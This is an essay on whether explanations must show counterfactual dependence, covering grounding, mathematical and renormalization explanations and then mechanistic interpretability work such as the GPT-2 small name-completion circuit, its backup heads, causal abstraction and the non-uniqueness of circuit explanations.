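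Backups also occur outside causal explanation. Roski gives the example of Robin, who has robbed a bank and committed tax fraud. Robin is a criminal because he robbed a bank, but he would have been a criminal anyway because of the fraud. Philosophers call this relation grounding, in which one fact holds in virtue of another. In *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, Reutlinger argues that his theory covers explanations of this kind. His dependency condition requires only that the outcome would have been different under some possible change, and Robin would not have been a criminal if he had committed no crimes.

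Roski replies that such a loose condition is trivial. For any two facts f and g that could have failed to hold, and any condition C incompatible with g, it is true that if f had not held and C had, g would not have held. In this sense, whether Robin is a criminal depends on the price of tea. But if we consider only alternatives close to the actual situation, whether Robin is a criminal no longer depends on the robbery, because Robin also committed other crimes.

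Woodward's method suggests how dependence could be neither trivial nor absent. Given the robbery, Robin would have been a criminal even without the fraud, so we may suppose that he committed no fraud. His being a criminal then depends on the robbery. No similar supposition makes it depend on the price of tea. The monist still has to show that a method designed for causes applies to grounding, and it may not apply in every case. But Roski's objection does not show that dependence must be either trivial or absent.

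### Opposite points on the equator

Khalifa and colleagues' main objection is that even if all explanations support counterfactuals, not all of them explain by doing so. Similarly, human beings design every car, but having human designers isn't what makes a car work, since a car designed by another intelligent species would carry passengers just as well. Marc Lange had earlier argued, along similar lines, that a mathematical explanation can mention causes without working by describing them.

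Their main example adapts one of Lange's. At every moment, two points on the equator, exactly opposite each other, have the same temperature. Local weather can explain why each of these points has the temperature it does, but not why there must always be such a pair.

To see why there must be, let T(x) be the temperature at a point x, let x′ be the point opposite, and define

D(x) = T(x) − T(x′)

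Suppose it is 31 degrees at x and 24 degrees at x′. Then D(x) is 7, and D(x′) is 24 − 31 = −7, because the point opposite x′ is x. In general D(x′) = −D(x), so unless both are zero, one is positive and the other negative. Temperature varies continuously along the equator, so D does too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes two values also takes every value between them. So somewhere on the way from x to x′ there is a point c with D(c) = 0, which means c has the same temperature as the point opposite it.

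This derivation shows that the pair must exist. The laws of physics guarantee that temperature is continuous, and the pair's existence follows mathematically from that continuity. Khalifa and colleagues argue that showing this necessity is a legitimate function of an explanation, and that the derivation does so without any claim about what would have happened otherwise.

A monist needs a counterfactual about continuity, and one is easy to find. If temperature were discontinuous, with one half of the equator at 30 degrees and the other half at 20, every point would differ by 10 degrees from the point opposite, so no two opposite points would have the same temperature.

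One of Khalifa and colleagues' two answers to counterfactuals of this sort is that a discontinuous temperature would violate the laws governing heat and energy, so it is unclear what would be true if it occurred. On the standard theory, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, we evaluate a counterfactual by considering the situations most similar to the actual one in which its supposition is true. If continuity were part of the nature of temperature, a discontinuous temperature would be strictly impossible, and every counterfactual that supposes one would be trivially true.

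However, scientists make suppositions like this all the time. Wilson (2021), in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, argues that we need counterfactuals with physically impossible antecedents even to say what the world would be like if a false theory were true. The question of what the equator would be like without continuity is therefore hard to dismiss as meaningless, even though this argument doesn't answer it.

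Their other answer is more serious. They say that even if there might have been no matching pair, this is irrelevant to showing that there must be one. We can follow the derivation from start to finish without thinking about jumps in temperature.

That is correct, but it does not prove that the counterfactual is incidental. Someone who could recite the derivation but did not know that it fails without continuity would not fully understand why the pair exists. The comparison with cars is also imperfect. We can imagine a car without a human designer, but we can't imagine the derivation in a world where continuity makes no difference, since it is a mathematical fact that a discontinuous temperature can leave every pair unmatched. Critics can answer that even something inseparable may be incidental, as the sound of a heartbeat is to keeping us alive.

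### When the details make no difference

Other explanations seem to do the reverse of what monists require, because they show that changes would not have mattered. When a fluid is close to its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows the rule

Ψ ∝ ε^β

where Ψ is the difference in density and ε measures the distance from the critical temperature. Very different fluids share the same exponent β, and so do some magnets, for which Ψ measures magnetization instead.

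Physicists explain this by renormalization. They replace small groups of interacting particles with single larger units, rescale the result to resemble the original system, and repeat. This gradually removes the details that distinguish the systems, so their descriptions converge.

Monists such as Reutlinger and Mark Povich say that the systems have the same exponent because they share certain features, such as the number of spatial dimensions and certain symmetries, and that a system without these features would have had a different exponent. In the simplest model of a magnet, for example, β is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three.

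Khalifa and colleagues suspect that such counterfactuals are incidental too. In their example, Priscilla would not have bought a cup of coffee if she had never been born, but her birth doesn't explain why she bought it. The comparison seems unfair, because the number of dimensions not only makes the behaviour possible but also affects the value of the exponent, much as the force on the pedal affects the speed of the car.

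They give more weight to the question of why all the systems with this behaviour have the same dimensions and symmetries. They answer that differences in microscopic detail don't change these features, and that nothing else could have changed them. The first part of the answer supports the claim that these features would have been the same if the details had been different, which is nearly the opposite of counterfactual dependence.

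Physicists probably don't ask this question. Khalifa and colleagues quote the physicist Michael Fisher, who wrote that if an exponent depends on the dimension and symmetry "but on no other factors", a theorist has to explain why. But Fisher is asking about the exponent, and he already assumes that it depends on something. The second part of their answer is also a claim about where any difference would have to come from, which sounds like a claim about dependence.

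Jansson and Saatsi (2016) give a more general reply in *Explanatory Abstractions*. They deny that abstract explanations are a special kind that explains by showing that the outcome doesn't depend on the details. They distinguish several senses in which an explanation can be abstract, and argue that a counterfactual account of causal explanation extends naturally to explanations that leave out nearly all the physical detail. Khalifa and colleagues object that Jansson and Saatsi's cases are too easy, because the particular facts in them, unlike the continuity of temperature, could readily have been different.

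### Supposing that mathematics were different

Since 2020, monists have mostly tried to make sense of counterfactuals about what is impossible. *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-Causal Explanation* (2022) extends the counterfactual theory to explanations within pure mathematics, where every fact is necessary, so no conditions could have been different.

Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, also uses counterfactuals with mathematically impossible antecedents, but to explain facts about the physical world. In the strawberry example, one such counterfactual might be that if 23 had been divisible by five, the mother could have divided her strawberries evenly. On the Lewis–Stalnaker theory, this counterfactual and the claim that she would still have failed are both true, but only trivially.

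Povich therefore needs a different account of these counterfactuals. He starts from the idea that mathematical statements express rules for using concepts rather than describe abstract objects. For example, "3 is prime" expresses a rule that lets us infer "there are a prime number of particles" from "there are three particles". He hopes to use this idea to make sense of impossible mathematical suppositions without assuming that numbers exist in any substantial sense.

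Povich rejects the claim that dependence is sometimes incidental. He says that all scientific explanations can answer what-if questions, and that this ability is what makes them explanatory. But even a successful theory of impossible counterfactuals would show only that the strawberry and equator explanations support nontrivial counterfactuals. Showing that they explain by supporting those counterfactuals would take a further argument. A critic could accept everything Povich says about what the counterfactuals mean and still think that the explanations work because of their derivations.

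Roski suggests that monists could instead look for the common feature in what underlies the counterfactuals. Explanations may all give information about dependence relations, such as causation and grounding, that run in one direction and obey general laws. This is close to Pincock's proposal, and it avoids the problem with Mars because the set depends on the planet and not the other way round. But Roski leaves the details for later, and without them it is hard to say whether the pair of points depends on the continuity of temperature in this way.

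Whether dependence is what makes each explanation succeed matters less for the question of a shared criterion than Khalifa and colleagues suggest. They think the modest view is barely worth defending if dependence is sometimes incidental, but a criterion that helps us reject pseudo-explanations is useful even if it doesn't explain why the remaining explanations succeed. If a researcher says that a component explains a network's behaviour, but the behaviour stays the same under every intervention on that component, even with all the backups held fixed, there is good reason to doubt the explanation. If the behaviour does change, we still have to ask what else we learn from the explanation. We may learn very little from one that cites a change to the input that would have reversed a single decision, and a great deal from one that describes how the parts of a network work together.

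## A mechanistic case: how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 small is a language model with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that performs the task. As far as they knew, nobody had traced a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output on this scale before. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit also contains a backup cause, so we can use it to test whether explanations need counterfactual dependence.

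### Three steps and 26 heads

In the example, Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

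Comparing only the two names, the model gave the right one a higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences. The figures are lower when the model has to produce the right name over every other word. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, report 92% on their own sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Wang and colleagues are therefore explaining why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", not why it produces a name at all.

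The model represents each word by a list of numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads carry information from one word's list to another's. A head working at one word compares a "query" computed from that word with "keys" computed from that word and the earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's word, and it copies information from the words it attends to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads.

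To complete the sentence correctly, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads do this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Two previous token heads and four induction heads get the same result by another route. The previous token heads mark the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads look for this mark when the name comes up again.
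2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John". They use it to change the queries of the name mover heads, which then pay less attention to "John".
3. Three name mover heads, also working at the final "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name mover heads work against the third step by lowering the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The remaining eight heads are backups, which normally do little.

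### Tracing one path at a time

If we overwrite a head's output, everything later in the network can react. We then can't tell whether the head affected the final scores directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these routes. To test whether a head directly affects some later part of the network, such as another head's query or the final scores, they

1. run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", and save all the activations;
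2. run the original sentence again, with the chosen head's output taken from the altered version and every other head frozen at its original output;
3. save the value that the later part would take in this run;
4. run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the later part with the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences and worked backwards from the output. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the final scores, including the three name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Working back from those, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

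The researchers also checked what the heads do. The name movers gave the correct name, such as "Mary", 59% of their attention on average. When they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the five words the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about where the first "John" is and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different, and found that

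logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. If we invert only the position signal, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, which is also negative, so the model now preferred "John". This is counterfactual dependence of the kind Woodward described for the gas pedal.

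If the model relies on detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John's gift, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

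### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit as a whole, they ran the model with every head outside it knocked out. They replaced each of these heads' outputs with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which names occur but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. They applied three criteria:

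- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after the same damage to both.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a difference. Each head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

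Nobody can check every set K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The mismatch was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the hardest tests and that they can't readily interpret the sets that produce these large mismatches.

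The completeness test is useful because faithfulness is too easy to achieve. A circuit with only 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full one, but removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. The minimality result is weaker than it sounds, since a head can pass the test by contributing just 1% under specially chosen conditions.

### When the name movers are gone

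When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the ordinary name movers, while the other four behave in various ways.

The backup heads only partly explain the small drop. After the damage, the negative heads also pushed against the right name less, and one began to push towards it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the backup heads and the negative heads compensate by different mechanisms.

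The name movers are like the mains in the hospital with a generator. They normally supply the answer, but without them the model would still give "Mary" the higher probability, so in the simple sense this result does not depend on them.

Woodward's reply is to hold the backup fixed, which path patching does. When Wang and colleagues changed a single name mover, they froze every other head at its original output so that the backups could not react, and the logit difference fell a long way. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea after removing all three name movers. On their sentences, the removal alone changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. The logit difference fell sharply when they also held fixed the original outputs of the heads that their method identified as backups. Removing the name movers and the documented backups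 together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Holding components fixed at their actual values also distinguishes the heads that produced the answer from those that were only available. The answer depends on the name movers when the backups are left nearly inactive, as they were, but hardly depends on the backups when the name movers are left running. This is the right result for a single sentence, just as a hospital's backup generator doesn't explain why the lights are on if it is switched off. The generator does help explain why the lights are so reliable, and for the same reason the backups belong in an explanation of the model's general ability to do the task.

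So the case refutes the criterion that an explanation must cite something whose removal would change the outcome. It neither refutes nor establishes the modest monist's version, which lets us freeze the backups before the removal. A defender of the cluster view can say that the name movers explain the answer because they actually copied "Mary", and that freezing the backups only helps us confirm this. Some of the evidence fits that reading, since researchers can see where a head attends in an ordinary run without changing anything.

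The result also depends on how precisely we state what we are explaining. A 5% fall in the logit difference means that the probabilities changed. If we are explaining the exact probabilities, Reutlinger's dependency condition is therefore satisfied without freezing. Only the fact that the model prefers "Mary" survives the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text, across models of several sizes and families, and it was imperfect there too. The perfect backups that philosophers imagine may be rare in real networks.

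We can hold the backups fixed only if we know which heads they are. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation in the intact model and no effect when ablated. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at recovering the eight documented backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the growth is specific to removing the name movers.

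A component that seems to make no difference may therefore still be part of the explanation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out more generally that interventions on single components systematically miss causes when several components are each sufficient for the effect. He cites David Lewis, who held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation.

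### Parts, activities and organization

Philosophers of mechanism require an explanation to show more than dependence. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) adopt an account from the philosophy of biology on which mechanistic explanations of systems describe "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". Such an explanation must identify a system's parts, describe what each one does, and show how together they produce the behaviour.

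The name circuit meets these requirements fairly well. Its parts are the heads, and their activities are detecting, suppressing and copying. The heads are also organized so that each group can use the results of the one before. Those that detect the repeated name are in layers 0 to 6, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10.

But the description has gaps. Wang and colleagues left out the network's MLP layers, which process each word's numbers separately. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The researchers also don't know how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John", and they omitted some checks on the heads that detect the repeat.

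Kästner and Crook's own example sets a higher standard. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit of more than 50,000 parameters that detects curves in an image classifier. They then built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the connections by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The closest Wang and colleagues came to this was running their circuit with the other heads' outputs replaced by averages. But an explanation can leave out details and still be mechanistic, just as an account of how the heart pumps blood can leave out the chemistry of muscle cells.

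The organization also matters because dependence at each step does not guarantee dependence overall. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, each head in a chain could depend on the one before it without the output depending on the first. Wang and colleagues guard against this by measuring every path's effect on the final logit difference.

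However, this precaution can exclude components that only help to build an intermediate result. Mueller found such a gap in an explanation of how another small model, Pythia 70M, continues numbered lists. In the published circuit, an important component that represents the next item in a sequence had no inputs. When he looked for what that component's activity depended on, he found earlier components that detect particular numbers and lists of numbers. A good description of a mechanism may have to include such components even if the output doesn't noticeably depend on them.

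### What counts as removing a part

The 87% faithfulness score depends on several choices about how to test the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by knocking out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, the score rose, and in the version that best represents the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. The score fell when they knocked out whole heads using activations from a single altered sentence rather than an average over many. It also fell when they ignored the word positions at which each head is supposed to work.

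The circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and averaging those percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues compared the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores.

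The scores for individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit may therefore explain why the model prefers the right name on average without explaining its answer to a particular sentence.

Some of this sensitivity is less worrying because different ablations answer different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network built to report the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. If we replace this connection's activation with one from another input, nothing changes, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we set it to zero, the network loses the positions, so the connection seems essential.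 Both results are correct. Similarly, replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their average over sentences with other names tests what makes it choose "Mary" over "John", while setting them to zero also tests what makes it produce a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

The choice of ablation helps to fix what we want to explain (the explanandum), because it determines which alternative we compare with the actual case. Explanations that depend on this choice can still meet a criterion of counterfactual dependence, as long as researchers state the alternative. This defence doesn't cover choices that have nothing to do with the explanandum, such as the order in which we average percentages.

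The *MIB* benchmark deals with part of the problem by fixing the altered version of each sentence in advance. It also replaces the single faithfulness score with two. One measures how well a circuit captures the components that help the model get the right answer, and the other measures how closely it matches the model, including the model's unhelpful components. The distinction matters because a circuit can do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Without the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues' circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model.

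On the second score, where 0 is a perfect match across circuits of different sizes, random circuits in GPT-2 small got 0.75. Methods that use activations from the altered sentences to find important connections got 0.02 for an exact version and 0.03 for a fast approximation. The same approximation did worse with averages, scoring 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark tests every circuit with altered sentences, which favors methods that use them too.

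A close match to the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, so the benchmark includes a network trained to perform the same task by a known circuit. The exact method, which did best on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28 at identifying this circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect. Random guesses scored 0.44, and the best method on this network scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have scored low because they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when several are missing.

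The second reason is the difficulty that the backup heads raise, and testing components in combination helps with it. When Gong and colleagues added the heads their method found to an incomplete version of the name circuit, its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight other models, circuits completed this way also did better than circuits completed with the same number of random components.

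## A causal case: matching a small network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Wang and colleagues started with the parts of a network and worked out what each one did. Researchers can also start with a simple algorithm and ask whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network follows an algorithm. On this theory, an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to interventions on parts of the network that have the same effects.

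### Swapping in another sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Someone doing this by hand might first work out S = a + b and then add c. The network always gives the right total, but this doesn't show that it computes S along the way, because any correct procedure would give the same total.

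To find out, we choose a location L in the network where S might be, such as a group of neurons. We then take a base input, (1,2,3), and a source input, (4,5,6), and make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network:

- In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If we run the base but replace its S with the source's, the result is 9 + 3 = 12.
- In the network, we run the source and record the activations at L. We then run the base, but overwrite its activations at L with the recorded ones.

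This is called an interchange intervention. If L plays the role of S, the network should also output 12, which is not the right answer for either input.

A failure can be informative. If the output is still 6, the network probably doesn't use L, or another part makes up for the change. If it is 15, L carries the whole total. If it is 9, L may carry just one of the three digits, since replacing any one of them adds three.

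Getting 12 from this one swap is weak evidence that L carries a + b. If L carried b + c instead, the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11), because each source digit is three more than the corresponding base digit. The source (4,5,9) separates the two hypotheses, since the swap would then give 9 + 3 = 12 if L carries a + b and 1 + 14 = 15 if L carries b + c.

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Let N(b, s) be the network's output for base b after a swap from source s, let A(b, s) be the algorithm's, and let X be the set of inputs. If we test every pair,

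accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) with N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / |X|²

With three digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. A location that did nothing would still score 6.7%, because the base and the source sometimes have the same a + b. On a yes-or-no task, a useless location could score far higher, so we have to compare the accuracy with chance.

A network can do its task perfectly and still fail to match a proposed algorithm when activations are swapped. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer for all four of its possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 swaps to test. The network and the algorithm disagree after six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

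### What a match tells us

An alignment map states which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and which activations count as each of the variable's values. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) require that different variables correspond to parts that don't overlap. The map can ignore some neurons and give many different activations the same value.

In the addition example, the activations for (4,5) and (3,6) should both count as S = 9. A match therefore also shows which differences don't matter. Geiger and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's case of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

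The parts need not be single neurons. Suppose two neurons store two variables along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron's activation mixes both variables, but we can separate them by rotating the coordinates back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method for finding a suitable rotation. The method makes each swap in the rotated coordinates, converts the result back into ordinary activations, and adjusts the rotation step by step so that the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible.

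This is stronger evidence than probing provides. In probing, researchers train a second, usually small, model to read a variable off the activations. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, the activations at L might correlate with c even though swapping them doesn't change how c contributes to the total.

They also applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT, an earlier language model, answered 88.5% of the hardest test questions correctly. Its activations partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler model answered 46.3% correctly and showed no such match.

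However, a match may show that a group of neurons carries a + b without showing how the earlier neurons produce that sum or how the later ones add c to it. By contrast, the account of the name-completion circuit explains that the name mover heads copy a name by attending to it. An explanation that only locates the variables would have the features on Rice and Rohwer's causal list, but it would mainly describe how the algorithm's steps are organized, not how the network's parts are. It is therefore at best a partial mechanistic explanation by Kästner and Crook's standard.

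### The claim to be a common foundation

Geiger and colleagues argue in their later work that causal abstraction provides a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They describe the following methods as special cases of it:

| Methods | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, path patching, causal mediation analysis, causal tracing | Replace activations with those from another run, sometimes along a single path |
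| Circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, concept erasure | Remove or scramble some of the information in the network and see how the output changes |
| Sparse autoencoders, differential binary masking, distributed alignment search | Look for the units on which to intervene, which may be spread across many neurons |
| Activation steering | Change activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction |

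If they are right, we can ask for each of these methods how closely the network matches a simpler causal model under some set of interventions. Researchers can choose which interventions to test and how to measure the difference between the outputs. In the *MIB* benchmark, for example, Mueller and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how faithfully an algorithm represents a language model.

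Causal abstraction is the closest interpretability has come to a proposed shared criterion, and it fits well with the view that explanations show what the outcome depends on. But describing a method in its terms doesn't show that the method's results explain anything. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, re-describes activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. These features can suggest hypotheses, but they don't explain a behaviour until someone shows how the behaviour depends on them.

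The theory's requirements are also very easy to meet in some cases. Geiger and colleagues extend it to LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that people can read. They treat each model as a causal chain with only two variables, the input and the output. Anything that turns inputs into outputs has such a chain, and they say that LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure in between.

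### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If an algorithm passes the test, we might assume that it is the algorithm the network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough to search almost completely. They trained the networks to compute Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs A and B is 1. An algorithm for XOR combines simpler operations called logic gates, as in

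(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B)

or "at least one, and not both".

They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first starts with circuits, so they listed every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and kept those that computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation passed if it was consistent, meaning that running the network and then reading off a gate's value gave the same result as reading off the values of the gate's inputs and applying the gate to them.

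The second strategy starts with candidate algorithms. For each one, it searches for groups of neurons that could play the role of the algorithm's intermediate variables, and requires an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. It discards redundant versions of the same alignment.

In this one network, they found

- 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly;
- 45,543 consistent interpretations of those circuits, an average of 535.8 for each;
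- 159 perfect alignments, although they tried only two algorithms, and both of them passed.

In another XOR network, a full search found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR tested on this network had perfect alignments.

Some of these differences are less serious than the totals suggest. Two of the four formulas are the one above and

¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

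which says "neither both nor none". They match the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, a single neuron counts as "not both" if the cut-off between 0 and 1 is −0.003, and as "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321. Its activation must therefore be highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. If we let the neuron have three values instead of two, one description might cover both readings.

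But each of these readings meets the criteria as it stands, and relabelling cannot account for all the differences between them. In the first network, for example, the 85 circuits contain different sets of neurons and connections. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which they found nothing that met the criteria. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation.

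Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models may have fewer rival explanations, but someone would have to show this.

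### Why different goals do not remove the conflict

A pluralist about explanation might not find this troubling, since explanations that answer different questions or simplify in different ways don't compete. For example, we can explain a sum on a calculator by describing either its circuits or the rules of arithmetic.

Méloux and colleagues ruled out this reply by first setting the same goal for every candidate explanation, which is to explain how one trained network turns its inputs into outputs. They also compared only candidates that simplify the network by the same strategy. They call two such explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

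The second kind of conflict seems milder. A network might store the same information twice, much as GPT-2 small has backup name movers, so both locations could be correct. It is harder to accept two different accounts of what the same neurons compute on the same inputs. If an explanation must be right about the factors it cites, at least one of these accounts does not explain the network, even though both pass the test.

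Dependence may still be necessary, but these tests aren't sufficient if an explanation also has to identify the algorithm the network really uses.

Méloux and colleagues consider dropping the demand for a unique explanation. For some purposes, an explanation only needs to let us predict and control the network. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so uniqueness may be too much to ask for.

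For those who do want a single explanation, they suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out and to test the explanation against several criteria at once. Choosing the simplest candidate didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

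Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any alignment map, as long as we can reverse it. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
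- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and still leave at least one free in every layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

They consider these assumptions reasonable. For example, they prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second holds almost surely before training for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They concede that the third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

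We can see roughly how the proof works by inventing a strange algorithm for the addition task. It first computes D = a − b and then returns D + 2b + c. This gives the right total, but we have no reason to think the network works this way. If the base is (1,2,3) and the source is (9,5,6), the source's D is 4, so after a swap the algorithm returns 4 + 4 + 3 = 11.

To make the network agree, the alignment map works as follows:

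1. Each input leaves its own distinctive activations, so the map can identify the input from them.
2. It calculates D for that input and stores it in one new coordinate. It keeps a record of the input in the others.
3. After the swap, the coordinates combine D = 4 with a record of (1,2,3). No real input produces this combination, so the map is free to translate it into any activations that don't already have another use.
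4. It chooses activations that make the rest of the network output 11.

The swap then succeeds every time, but only because we built the algorithm into the map. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples instead of a general pattern.

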